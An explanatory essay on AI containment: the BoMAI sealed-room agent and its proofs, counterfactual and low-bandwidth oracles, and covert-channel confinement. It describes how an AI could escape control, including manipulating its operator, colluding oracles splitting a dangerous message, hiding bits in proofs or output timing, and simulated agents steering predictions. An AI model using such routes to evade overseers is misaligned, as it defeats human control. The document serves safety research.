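An agent that always trusted its leading model might never learn that other actions earn more reward. Reinforcement learners therefore need to explore by trying actions that don't currently look best. Cohen didn't want BoMAI to choose its own experiments. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* explains that a purely curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether that produced a large reward.

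Instead, a human mentor sometimes chooses every action for a whole episode. The mentor is a different person from the operator, who replies and gives rewards as usual. From these episodes BoMAI learns both how the world responds and how the mentor tends to act. The probability that the mentor takes over is

$$p=\min\{1,\;\eta\,\mathrm{IG}\},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}$ is the expected information gain, a measure of how much BoMAI expects its beliefs to change if the mentor runs the next episode. The constant $\eta$ is a positive number that the designers choose.

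BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely and expects a mentor-led episode to show which is true. The expected information gain is then one bit, and with $\eta=0.1$ the mentor takes over with 10% probability. Once BoMAI is 99% sure of one hypothesis, the expected gain is only about 0.08 bits and the probability falls to 0.8%.

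### What Cohen and colleagues prove about its abilities

The limited exploration theorem shows that BoMAI relies on the mentor less and less. Let $p_i$ be the mentor's probability of running episode $i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_i^2\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}\;<\;\infty.$$

Here $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of BoMAI's initial beliefs, which measures how uncertain they are. The other two quantities are the prior weights on the mentor's true policy, $\pi^h$, and on the true world, $\mu$.

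In the proof, the mentor runs episode $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the expected information gain from a mentor-led episode is at least $p_i/\eta$. The expected gain from each episode is therefore at least $p_i^2/\eta$. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and can gain only a finite amount of information, so the sum of the $p_i^2$ must be finite. This bound uses BoMAI's own beliefs about what will happen. Dividing it by the weight BoMAI gave to the truth gives a bound that holds in the real world.

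If $\eta=0.1$, the entropy is 10 bits and the truth has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the bound is 1,000. An episode with at least a 10% chance of calling the mentor adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such episodes is at most 100,000. A realistic model of the world would have a far smaller prior weight, so the bound would be astronomically large.

The mentor's work may never end, even if the sum of squares is finite. If the probability in episode $i$ were $1/i$, the mentor would run about 14 of the first million episodes, and the total would keep growing very slowly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor. The operators could also dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied, but would then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

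Another theorem compares rewards. Let $V_i^B$ be the true expected reward in episode $i$ under BoMAI, and $V_i^h$ the expected reward if the mentor ran that episode. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\big(V_i^B-V_i^h\big)\ge 0.$$

This means that for any margin, however small, BoMAI eventually stops falling short of the mentor by more than that margin.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues first show that the leading model's predictions become accurate both when BoMAI follows its own plans and when the mentor is in charge. In the first case, a model that keeps making wrong predictions loses weight to the true one. In the second, a lasting error would mean that BoMAI could still learn from mentor-led episodes. The probability of calling the mentor would then stay above some fixed level, which the limited exploration theorem rules out.

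BoMAI picks the policy for which its leading model predicts the most reward, so that prediction is at least as high as the model's prediction for the mentor's policy. If the model's estimate for each policy is off by at most 0.1, BoMAI's true expected reward can be at most 0.2 below the mentor's. This possible shortfall shrinks to zero as the errors do.

Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because the result holds whatever task earns the reward. They expect BoMAI to do far better than people, since it would learn everything its observations could teach it. Given enough relevant data, it might propose groundbreaking cancer research even if its mentor knew little about cancer. This is speculation. The theorem guarantees only that BoMAI will eventually do about as well as the mentor, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor performs poorly.

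The guarantee is also about reward, which depends on the operator's approval and not directly on whether an answer is correct. The comparison with the mentor always starts from the current situation, so if BoMAI's early mistakes have made the operator distrustful, the theorem compares it with a mentor who faces the same distrustful operator.

### Why nobody can run it

These theorems assume that BoMAI gives positive prior weight to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. If a hypothesis starts with zero weight, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it.

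Nobody knows the true model in advance, so the designers have to include an enormous range of candidates, such as every computable model. Operators leave the room between episodes, and what they type next week may depend on a conversation or an election. Predicting their replies perfectly therefore requires a model of the entire world, and BoMAI has to simulate that world alongside a vast number of alternatives.

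Planning also takes far too much computation. If the agent writes ten messages of 100 characters each, using 27 symbols, there are about $10^{1431}$ possible sequences of messages, even before counting the operator's possible replies. Cohen has suggested replacing the exhaustive search with a method that samples promising plans, but says that researchers would have to check whether each such shortcut kept the agent safe.

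Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI is "wildly intractable". They compare it to minimax, which plays games perfectly by examining every line of play and came long before practical programs such as AlphaZero.

A commenter on the forum post asked why anyone with such a good model of physics wouldn't simply simulate a person and give them a long time to think, which seemed safer and more useful. Cohen answered that a practical version would use rough models of people, as people do, and would still far outperform them. The commenter replied that researchers should then judge safety and usefulness under the same conditions. If the agent became safe only once it was too slow to be useful, the proof would be a poor guide to faster versions. Cohen agreed with the principle but didn't think BoMAI's safety depended on it being slow.

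Later researchers have applied short-sighted, or myopic, optimisation to trainable agents. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that trains each action only on its immediate reward, but this reward includes approval based on the action's expected long-term value. The approval doesn't depend on what later happens. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) lists myopia among the possible ways to stop agents from interfering with their own reward, and raises concerns about each.

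### Compared with the counterfactual oracle

Both designs need a myopic agent and make the reward final before a reader can change the outside world. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, the reward is already fixed at 0 when the operator starts reading, so the operator's opinion of the answer cannot affect it. BoMAI's operator reads the answer and then decides the reward while the door is still locked. BoMAI can therefore earn more reward by influencing the operator's judgement, including through deception or threats inside the room.

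The designs suit different questions. A counterfactual oracle can forecast a share price three months ahead because a machine can wait for the result, whereas BoMAI's operator would have to spend those three months in the room. BoMAI is better suited to work that a person can judge on the spot, such as a mathematical proof or a plan for an experiment. Its operator can also ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible in an erasure event because nobody reads the first answer.

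BoMAI also gets far more feedback, because it receives a reward at every timestep rather than only after rare erasures. It loses no answers, but someone has to sit in the room for every episode unless a program can grade the answers.

Like the counterfactual oracle, BoMAI has no reason to cause the bank run from the earlier example, because its episode ends before savers can hear the forecast. But the counterfactual oracle's forecast has to match what happens whenever an erasure occurs, while BoMAI's forecast only has to convince the operator.

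BoMAI depends on the room staying sealed until the last reward is final. If a message got out during the episode, someone outside might be able to act on it in time to affect the remaining rewards, and power outside the room would become useful to BoMAI again. The counterfactual oracle depends instead on its random draw and its grader, so its reader doesn't have to be sealed in and can take the answer anywhere once the oracle is off.

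## The proof that the sealed-room agent becomes unambitious

The sealed room makes BoMAI unambitious only if its leading world-model, the one it plans with, correctly treats power outside the room as useless for earning reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if an assumption about memory holds, the leading model will probably become harmless eventually.

### Two models that fit the same history

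The rewards stored in the computer could still be altered after the door opens, for example by a process the agent had tricked the operator into starting outside.

An early version of the paper by Cohen and colleagues compares two world-models. The typed-reward model, $\nu^*$, simulates the world until the operator enters a reward, then outputs that reward. The stored-reward model, $\nu^\dagger$, continues the simulation for another year and outputs whatever number the computer's memory then holds for that timestep.

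If the operator types 0.7 and nobody alters the record, both models output 0.7. Their predictions differ only for plans that BoMAI hasn't tried. Suppose a certain message would lead the operator to build a second AI, which would break into the room within a year and overwrite every stored reward with a 1. The operator would give the message a reward of only 0.2. The typed-reward model predicts 0.2 for this plan and the stored-reward model predicts 1. An agent planning with the stored-reward model therefore has an incentive to influence the world outside the room, which is the incentive the room was meant to remove.

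Ordinary experience cannot settle which model is right. Both give the same probability to a history $h$ without tampering, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged:

$$\frac{w(\nu^\dagger\mid h)}{w(\nu^*\mid h)}=\frac{w(\nu^\dagger)}{w(\nu^*)}\cdot\frac{P_{\nu^\dagger}(h)}{P_{\nu^*}(h)}=\frac{w(\nu^\dagger)}{w(\nu^*)}.$$

If the stored-reward model starts out twice as probable as the typed-reward model, it is still twice as probable after a million normal episodes. Tampering would change that ratio, but in favour of the stored-reward model, and the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. The preference for the typed-reward model therefore has to come from the prior, the probabilities BoMAI starts with.

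### A prior that penalises memory

Each of BoMAI's world-models is a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a fixed table of rules. The machine reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes the operator's replies and rewards on a third. It also has two tapes for calculations, one with a fixed length of $\ell$ cells and one with unlimited length.

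During an episode, the machine can output replies and rewards but cannot move along the unlimited tape, so its computation has to fit on the short tape. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape but cannot output anything.

This suits the typed-reward model. While the door is locked, it only has to simulate the room. It can leave the outside world frozen and, after the episode ends, compute what happened there in the meantime. The stored-reward model has to output a reward during the episode, and that reward depends on what happens outside over the following year, so the model has to fit a simulation of that year onto the short tape.

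The prior makes such extra space costly. If a machine has $S$ internal states, Cohen and colleagues define its space as $\ell+\log_2 S$, because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell of memory. The prior weight of a world-model $\nu$ is

$$w(\nu)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{S^2N_S}\,\beta^{\,\mathrm{Space}(\nu)},$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The fraction shares out the weight among the many possible machines, and the power of $\beta$ penalises space.

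Suppose two models have the same number of states, but one needs ten more cells than the other. The larger model starts with 1,024 times less weight at $\beta=0.5$ and ten billion times less at $\beta=0.1$. This ratio stays the same as long as the two models fit the history equally well.

A small $\beta$ also slows learning, because accurate models need space too. If the true model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, BoMAI needs about 1,000 bits of evidence before the true model overtakes the crude one at $\beta=0.5$, and about 3,300 bits at $\beta=0.1$.

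### What counts as benign

Roughly, a world-model is benign if this episode's reward does not depend on anything the agent causes outside the room. This is awkward to make exact because a world-model only outputs symbols and has no part labelled "door" or "operator". Cohen and colleagues therefore define benign models by comparing their outputs with the real world.

The proof first defines a feature as a rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the real world, such as the reward the operator has just typed. A world-model "models" a feature $F$ if, for every sequence of actions, its rewards have the same probabilities that $F$ would have in reality if BoMAI took those actions. Maximising reward in the model is then the same as maximising $F$ in the world.

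A world-model is benign if it models some feature $F$ for which there is no causal path

$$\text{action}_i\to\text{outside event}\to F_i .$$

The typed-reward model is benign, but the stored-reward model isn't, and neither is a model whose rewards correspond to nothing recognisable in the world. The definition assumes that "the state of the real world" is well defined, a question Cohen and colleagues leave to metaphysics.

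### The theorem, step by step

The proof needs a strict standard of accuracy. A world-model is $\varepsilon$-accurate after episode $i$ if the probability it assigns to every future event is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, given the policy that BoMAI actually follows. The standard covers predictions about events at any future time, but not predictions about what would happen under plans that BoMAI never carries out.

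Let $\mu$ be a perfectly accurate world-model. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, for sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, every non-benign world-model that is $\varepsilon$-accurate uses more space than $\mu$, with probability 1. Intuitively, any accurate model has to track the room, and a model that also tracks outside events during the episode needs more memory.

Given this assumption, and a positive prior weight on the truth, the Eventual Benignity theorem states that

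$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P\big(\exists i_0\;\forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big)=1,$$

where $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the model that BoMAI plans with in episode $i$. By choosing a small enough $\beta$, designers can therefore make it as likely as they want that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models. The proof has four steps:

1. An earlier theorem of Hutter's shows that the leading model eventually becomes $\varepsilon$-accurate, with probability 1.
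2. Combine all the models that use more space than $\mu$ into one weighted average. The chance that this average ever fits the history $c$ times better than the truth is at most $1/c$. With a small enough $\beta$, $\mu$ starts with more than $c$ times the combined weight of those models, so the chance that any of them ever takes the lead is at most $1/c$.
3. By assumption, every accurate non-benign model uses more space than $\mu$.
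4. Once the leading model is accurate, it would have to use more space than $\mu$ if it were non-benign. Step 2 makes this as unlikely as the designers choose, so the leading model is probably benign.

For example, if $\mu$ starts with 1,000 times the combined weight of all the larger models, the chance of failure is at most one in 1,000. This chance never reaches zero for a fixed $\beta$, so Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "probably asymptotically unambitious". The theorem doesn't give a value for $\beta$ or $i_0$.

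The wait for $i_0$ comes from step 1, because the limit in step 2 applies from the first episode. The assumption doesn't apply to the leading model until that model is accurate. Before then, a crude non-benign model that uses less space than $\mu$ could lead, and BoMAI would plan with it.

The assumption is also less obvious than it first seems, because it compares non-benign models with the exact truth rather than with equally rough benign models. Suppose $\mu$ needs a million cells, a slightly simplified model of the room needs 900,000, and a rough simulation of the next year needs another 50,000. The resulting non-benign model uses 950,000 cells, fewer than $\mu$. The strict standard of accuracy makes such savings harder, since any simplification that keeps causing errors disqualifies the model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the assumption might follow from other reasonable ones, but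 they do not derive it.

### Ten Gym environments

Cohen and colleagues also tested the broader idea that a larger environment takes more memory to model. They used the September 2019 public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated reinforcement learning tasks. For each task, they picked the agent with the smallest network among the neural-network agents that scored above the median. They used the width of that network's largest hidden layer as a proxy for memory and the number of state variables as a proxy for the size of the environment. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of pixels is a poor measure of the environment's size.

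| Environment | State variables | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The trend is clear, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but it is weak evidence about the assumption. Leaderboard entrants chose these widths to score well, not to find the smallest network that would work. The networks also had to perform a task, which an agent can sometimes do without predicting its environment. Difficulty also varies along with size. The two BipedalWalker tasks have the same number of state variables, but one network is four times as wide as the other.

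More importantly, the table compares unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption concerns one environment contained in another, as the room is contained in the world. Cohen and colleagues propose testing nested environments next, having found no existing data on them. They present the table mainly to show that experiments could provide evidence about the assumption, and they "do not claim to settle the matter".

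### Christiano's objection to the limit

In the version of the design that Cohen posted for discussion in 2019, the proof used a prior that penalised computing time instead of memory. After each episode, a random draw determined whether the operator had to take a drug that caused amnesia before leaving. A model that simulated the future in advance had to base the simulation on one possible result of the draw. When the draw came out differently, the time spent on that simulation was wasted, so the model needed more computing time than the typed-reward model and started with less weight.

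In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano questioned whether a theorem about the limit needed any of this. If BoMAI acted on a plan to tamper with its memory, the two models would predict different rewards, and the one that was wrong would lose weight. A wrong model can survive only finitely many such tests, so BoMAI would eventually stop trying anyway. An agent could therefore be proven eventually safe and still make several attempts to seize power first.

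Cohen replied that he had deliberately looked for a design that didn't rely on dangerous trial and error. The prior was supposed to rule out the stored-reward model before BoMAI acted on it. Christiano agreed that this was a stronger goal than the one the theorem stated, but doubted that the design met it, because many other models could cause similar trouble and it might take trial and error to remove them. Cohen disagreed, arguing that every part of the proof made the models' predictions safe without testing them.

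The published proof has the same aim. Its space penalty counts against the stored-reward model even if the agent never tries to tamper, provided that this model needs more space than the true model. The theorem doesn't limit the harm that another non-benign model might do before BoMAI's predictions become accurate.

### Behaviour before the limit

Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, in this early period, BoMAI would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor could teach it this deliberately. It should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. Believing that no reward can come after the door opens would be enough to make it unambitious.

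This helps against a model in which someone outside can send BoMAI more reward after the door opens. It helps less against the stored-reward model, which predicts the same zeros after an early exit because the computer stores them. BoMAI cannot learn from experience with the door that nobody will be able to change the stored zeros later.

In the discussion, Cohen also suggested letting the mentor run a fixed number of episodes at the start. In that version of the proof, this could remove the stored-reward model before BoMAI first took control. The leading model might still be inaccurate and unsafe for a later period, but BoMAI would then have to be confused to be dangerous, like a self-driving car. Cohen couldn't think of a plausible and dangerous model for that period, but gave little weight to this because it had taken him months to notice the stored-reward model.

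Another of Christiano's objections exposed a flaw in the original prior, which penalised the time a world-model took to run but not the time needed to produce the model's description. A model could therefore look up precomputed predictions for the first $N$ episodes.

Suppose an honest simulation of physics takes $10^{15}$ steps and each step multiplies its weight by 0.999. Its weight then falls by a factor of about $e^{10^{12}}$, while a lookup table adds only a few bits to the description. Christiano estimated that the time penalty would have no effect until $N$ was far beyond any practical computation. Cohen conceded the point and estimated about a one in five chance that models containing agents with their own goals would dominate this version of the prior.

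### Simple universes with agents in them

Wei Dai's objection, which earned the largest prize, concerns where such agents might come from. Simulating real physics exactly on an ordinary computer can take exponentially long, so a prior that penalises computation time heavily disfavours the true model. A very short program could instead simulate a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants might work out that their universe is being used to make predictions, and invent a fast method of predicting BoMAI's operator. They would predict very accurately until they saw a chance to gain influence over the real world, then change their output so that BoMAI sent its operator a message that served their ends.

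Cohen argued that such a program would lose to one that ran the same prediction method directly, without having to simulate its inventors. Wei Dai answered that the direct program might be much longer, because it would have to spell out every trick for predicting a human being, while the other program only needs to specify a universe whose inhabitants have a reason to discover those tricks. Similarly, the shortest program that gets a robot from a planet without technology to another star is probably a general intelligence with the goal of getting there, not a list of solutions to all the problems on the way.

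Cohen still expected the simulated inventors to be slow enough for the time penalty to exclude them. Christiano thought they might exploit a bug in their own simulated physics to run programs at full speed. Cohen also proposed starting with a very small $\beta$, at which BoMAI would be useless but harmless, and gradually increasing its ability. Wei Dai worried BoMAI might become dangerous before it became useful, in which case designers could not find the right setting by trial and error. They didn't resolve this, and Wei Dai concluded that informal reasoning wasn't reliable enough to settle it.

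A model of this kind loses weight whenever it makes a false prediction, so it can mislead BoMAI only a finite number of times. Wei Dai asked for a limit on how long this could continue, since a single bad episode might be disastrous, but Cohen could not give one.

Another commenter described a model that might never make a detectable mistake. Suppose the mentor's best answer would earn 0.7, another answer would earn 0.9, and a third would earn 0.8 and also advance the model's own ends outside the room. The model predicts 0.7 and 0.8 correctly but predicts 0 for the answer that would earn 0.9. BoMAI chooses the answer worth 0.8, receives the predicted reward, and never tries the answer that would reveal the model's error.

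Cohen replied that the proof's assumption about wasted computation would exclude the model if it selected answers for their effects outside the room, and that the model was benign otherwise. The commenter accepted this. The published proof has to exclude such models through the Space Requirements Assumption instead, where the usual intuition is less helpful. The new prior doesn't penalize computing time or memory used between episodes. Simulated agents could do much of their work between episodes and leave only a compact set of predictions on the short tape, so it isn't obvious that they would need more space than $\mu$.

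David Krueger raised a related objection, that operators think about the future when they decide what to type, so an accurate model of an operator may already partly simulate what will happen outside. Cohen answered that the operator's thoughts would not cover everything a stored-reward model needs, so some of its extra computation would still be wasted. The same reply supports the space assumption, but the extra memory may be smaller than the picture of a frozen world suggests.

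### Changes to the proof and later work

Cohen says that Christiano's point about lookup tables led to a change in May 2019, which made the prior depend on the number of states in the Turing machine. Cohen also strengthened the assumption about wasted computation, but for technical reasons.

The version published in 2020 replaced the prior with one that penalised memory instead of time, and it no longer needed the amnesia drug. It made two assumptions instead of four: that the truth has a positive prior weight, and the Space Requirements Assumption. Cohen doesn't attribute the redesign to a particular objection, though Cohen and colleagues thank Wei Dai and Christiano for their feedback. The 2021 version added the number of internal states to the space penalty.

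The new proof is much shorter, partly because one assumption now covers more cases. The old proof used separate assumptions to exclude models that behaved differently on untested actions, or whose outputs matched nothing recognisable in the real world. Such models now count as non-benign, and the Space Requirements Assumption has to cover them too.

Cohen's later work strengthens the case for a special prior. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2022 that an advanced agent can never separate a message about its goal from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion. The two models of BoMAI's reward are a special case of this ambiguity.

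That argument explains why observations alone won't make BoMAI safe, but it doesn't show that benign models need less memory. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview about the 2022 paper, Cohen also discusses risk-averse agents and agents that imitate people. These are alternatives to relying on the space assumption and don't test it. It is unclear whether anyone has since run the comparison Cohen and colleagues proposed between an environment and a larger one that contains it.

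## Limiting how many bits get out: short answer lists and sealed walls

The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI can both write long answers, so if either has a reason to write a harmful one, nothing restricts what it can write. A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from its short list, so it could escape only if one of the listed answers happened to help it.

### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the list as

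$$L=\{l_1,l_2,\dots,l_m\}.$$

This is the menu of their naive oracle without the escape output $e$. Choosing one of $m$ options conveys at most $\log_2 m$ bits. A yes-or-no answer can convey one bit, a choice among 1,000 companies about 10, and a page of 2,000 characters drawn from 27 symbols about 9,500.

Designers can inspect every entry on the list, which is practical for a list of companies. Alternatively, they can estimate the length $K$ of the shortest dangerous message and allow any shorter message. This lets the oracle give more general answers, but nobody knows how to measure $K$, and it depends on the question. For example, "Yes" is a harmless answer to "Will it rain tomorrow?" but could be a disastrous one to "Is this vaccine safe?"

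The list defines only part of the question, and the reward defines the rest. To ask which company's shares will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

$$R(o)=\frac{|L|-r(o)}{|L|-1},$$

where $r(o)$ is the rank of the company that the oracle named. With 1,000 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, the hundredth best about 0.9 and the worst 0. The operators may not even need to state the rule. A capable oracle could work out what they are likely to reward, so they could ask for things that they would recognise but cannot define.

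Because people read and use every answer, they can also test every answer. In *Contest*, Armstrong applies this to choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funders support the team the oracle names and another team chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its team has done better after a year. The counterfactual version would almost never test the team the oracle named.

### When the answer picks the winner

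The drawback is that an answer people read can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which it doesn't, or for which the best answer stays the same anyway. They call the latter "top answer preserving". Let $\emptyset$ be a blank answer, which is also on the list. The condition is

$$\arg\max_{o'\in L}\mathbb{E}\big(R(o')\mid o=\emptyset\big)=\arg\max_{o'\in L}\mathbb{E}\big(R(o')\big).$$

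The left side is the answer that would have been best if the oracle had left its answer blank, and the right side is the best answer when people hear it. If the two match, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle.

Suppose that without an announcement, company A's shares would rise by 5% and company B's by 4%. If being named adds half a percentage point, A comes first whichever company the oracle names, so the condition holds. If being named adds three points, the company the oracle names comes first. The condition's left side then contains only A and its right side contains both companies, so the condition fails and the oracle decides the winner. The list limits the damage only by preventing the oracle from promoting a company that isn't on it.

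Operators cannot check the condition from ordinary use, because they never see what would have happened after a blank answer. They could find out by occasionally discarding an answer unread, as they would with a counterfactual oracle.

### Two oracles and a ten-bit question

A short list of allowed answers protects people only if the oracle's reward for each answer is final before the next question is asked. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could split a dangerous message into harmless pieces and give one in each answer. Several oracles that each answered one question could do the same if none had received its reward yet.

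Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of operators who trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. The operators might number the answers from 0 to 1,023, then ask one oracle for the first five binary digits and another for the last five.

Suppose the correct answer is 613 (10011 00101 in binary), and the answer 402 (01100 10010) would somehow lead people to release both oracles. Neither 01100 nor 10010 does harm alone. The operators have approved all 32 possible halves, but nobody has approved the 1,024 pairs those halves can form. A safe list $L$ does not guarantee that every pair in $L\times L$ is safe.

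If the operators can judge only the complete number, each oracle's reward depends on the other's answer. Both earn the ordinary reward for 613, and more if they escape by producing 402. If only one sends its half of 402, the result is wrong but harmless, and neither earns anything. To escape, they therefore have to choose the same dangerous message without communicating, much like the two counterfactual oracles that manipulated their readers together.

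Checking the first half before running the second oracle removes most of this danger. The first oracle earns its reward for 10011 alone, and the operators shut it down before they ask for the rest. The final answer must then lie between 608 and 639, so it cannot be 402. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that in this case "there is no problem", but a small risk remains. If one of the 32 remaining answers were dangerous, the second oracle could still choose it, because people would read its five bits together with the first five. To prevent this, the operators could inspect all 32 answers before they continue.

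Some questions are easier to divide than others. If experts are looking for the worst bug in a program with 32 files of 32 functions each, they can search the file that the first oracle names before anyone asks about functions. Finding the combination of a lock with 1,024 settings is harder to divide, because the experts need the whole number to open it.

### Adding up the bits

Asking $n$ questions with $m$ options each lets out up to

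$$n\log_2 m$$

bits. A hundred questions with 1,024 options convey 1,000 bits, enough for about 210 characters of text. Ten yes-or-no questions a day convey 3,650 bits in a year, enough for a paragraph of about 770 characters.

A myopic oracle has no reason to use this capacity for a message, but training might produce one that cares about later episodes. A limit on each answer wouldn't limit the total number of bits such an oracle could send, so operators could set a lifetime limit instead. If they considered messages of up to 50 bits safe, they could ask five questions with 1,024 options each and then stop. Replacing the oracle with a fresh copy wouldn't reset the count, since the copy might continue the same message.

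### The questions people proposed

Armstrong's contest offered a separate prize for low-bandwidth questions, which Wei Dai and a user called William_S shared. Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*.

Wei Dai's oracle would choose where to look for evidence of the most serious crime anyone was committing or planning. Its options are map coordinates combined with places to search, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators would search there, then search the suspects more thoroughly if they found enough evidence, and reward the oracle according to the seriousness of the crime. The entry suggests using this to run a "minimally intrusive police state".

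William_S's oracle would help people criticise a plan for building a safe AI. People list possible lines of criticism, the oracle picks one, and they pick another at random. They spend the same amount of time on both and reward the oracle if its choice was more useful. This is probably the safer of the two ideas, because people write every option and the oracle only directs their attention. The crime question needs a much longer list. Dividing the world's land into ten-metre squares gives about 1.5 trillion locations, or 40 bits, and choosing what to search at a location, such as the basement or the browser, takes more.

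Other entries let out more information than they seemed to. One asked which neighbourhoods people should evacuate before the next natural disaster, and allowed any combination of neighbourhoods as an answer. With 1,000 neighbourhoods, that amounts to 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

In another proposal, the oracle would rank a million experiments by their practical value. Software would choose three at random, and people would carry them out before seeing any of the ranking, so the oracle's opinion could not influence their work. Experts would then judge the results. The software would reveal which of the three the oracle had ranked highest and lowest, along with its ten overall favourites in random order, and delete everything else. Even so, naming ten favourites out of a million conveys nearly 180 bits.

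A short list of answers also doesn't help when a single choice matters a great deal. One entry asked the oracle to choose the best of several human-written plans. A commenter pointed out that if a hostile AI was about to arise and one plan would stop it, the oracle would recommend a different plan, because the victorious AI could give the oracle the maximum reward.

### Answers that only a machine reads

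The contest also produced ways to use long answers without letting people read them. One participant suggested having an oracle guess the lost passwords of bitcoin wallets. Software would paste each guess into the wallet, and the owners would pay a share of the money they recovered. The oracle would be choosing from an enormous range of passwords, but Armstrong accepted the entry because people would see very little of the output.

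The same participant proposed having the oracle produce mathematical proofs, which a simple program can check step by step. The proofs would then be published, since the participant assumed that a correct formal proof contains no hidden message. Armstrong disagreed because unnecessary lemmas and steps can hide a message in a valid proof. Other participants suggested accepting only the shortest proof and using a second proof, which people would never see, to show that nothing shorter exists. Several proofs may be equally short, so one of these participants proposed putting them in a fixed order and requiring the oracle to always use the first.

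A simpler method is to show no one the proof. People write the statement of a theorem, the oracle writes a proof, and a checker displays only "proved" or "not proved", so at most one bit gets out. If the checker is sound, the oracle cannot get it to accept a false statement, so people can trust "proved" even if they can't trust the oracle. People learn much less from "not proved", because the statement might be false, the proof might be too hard to find, or the oracle might have withheld it.

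A recent result shows how valuable that single bit could be. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, with no version written for people. The Lean community certified it the next day.

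If each of those lines left one arbitrary choice between two options, the code could hide 17 million bits, enough for a text about as long as *War and Peace*. A sealed checker would have let out one bit, and people would still have learned that the hypothesis is true. But they would not have seen the proof itself, which mathematicians can now study for new ideas. Alpöge also guided Claude through months of work, whereas a sealed oracle would have to find the proof from the statement alone.

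Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posed about such proofs. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean the same as the theorem mathematicians have in mind? Does the code run through Lean without errors? Is the theorem it establishes really the one announced? And could the proof be exploiting a flaw in the core of Lean itself? People could settle the first before running a sealed oracle, because they write the statement themselves. Software would have to answer the other three without anyone looking at the code. To reduce the risk from bugs, the operators could use several independently written checkers and display "proved" only if all of them accepted the proof.

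### Channels that nobody intended

A one-bit display may still let out more than one bit. Suppose the checker displays "proved" as soon as it finishes, and the oracle can control in which of 1,000 minutes that happens. The timing alone then conveys about 10 bits. Designers who anticipate this can prevent it by displaying every result at a time fixed in advance.

Computer scientists have studied this difficulty for decades. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how a customer could give confidential data to someone else's program and stop the program from passing it on. The confinement problem is hard partly because a leak usually leaves no sign.

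The program might write the data where another program can read it later. It might also use a legitimate output, such as the bill it sends for its services. If it can vary the last two digits of the bill without anyone noticing, each bill can carry more than six bits. Finally, it might use a covert channel, which is any feature of the system that nobody meant to carry information. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, give system load and power consumption as examples. A program could compute heavily for one second to signal a 1 and sit idle for one second to signal a 0. At that speed, 1,000 bits would take less than 17 minutes.

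To confine a program completely, designers would have to list and block every such channel. Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all, even in a moderately complex system.

### Guidelines for containing an AI

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, apply computer security to an AI that may be looking for a way out. They regard containment as a way to test an AI while researchers work on making it safe, not as a long-term solution. Their seven subproblems include predicting what the AI might try, controlling what it learns, dealing with human weaknesses, and making sure that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. They sort the available measures by how much they get in researchers' way:

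| Level | Examples | Burden on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, virtual machines, software sandboxes | Little |
| Medium | Keeping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, extra supervision tested with drills, specialised hardware | Modest |
| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before output; running the AI in encrypted form; a very inaccessible data centre | Severe |

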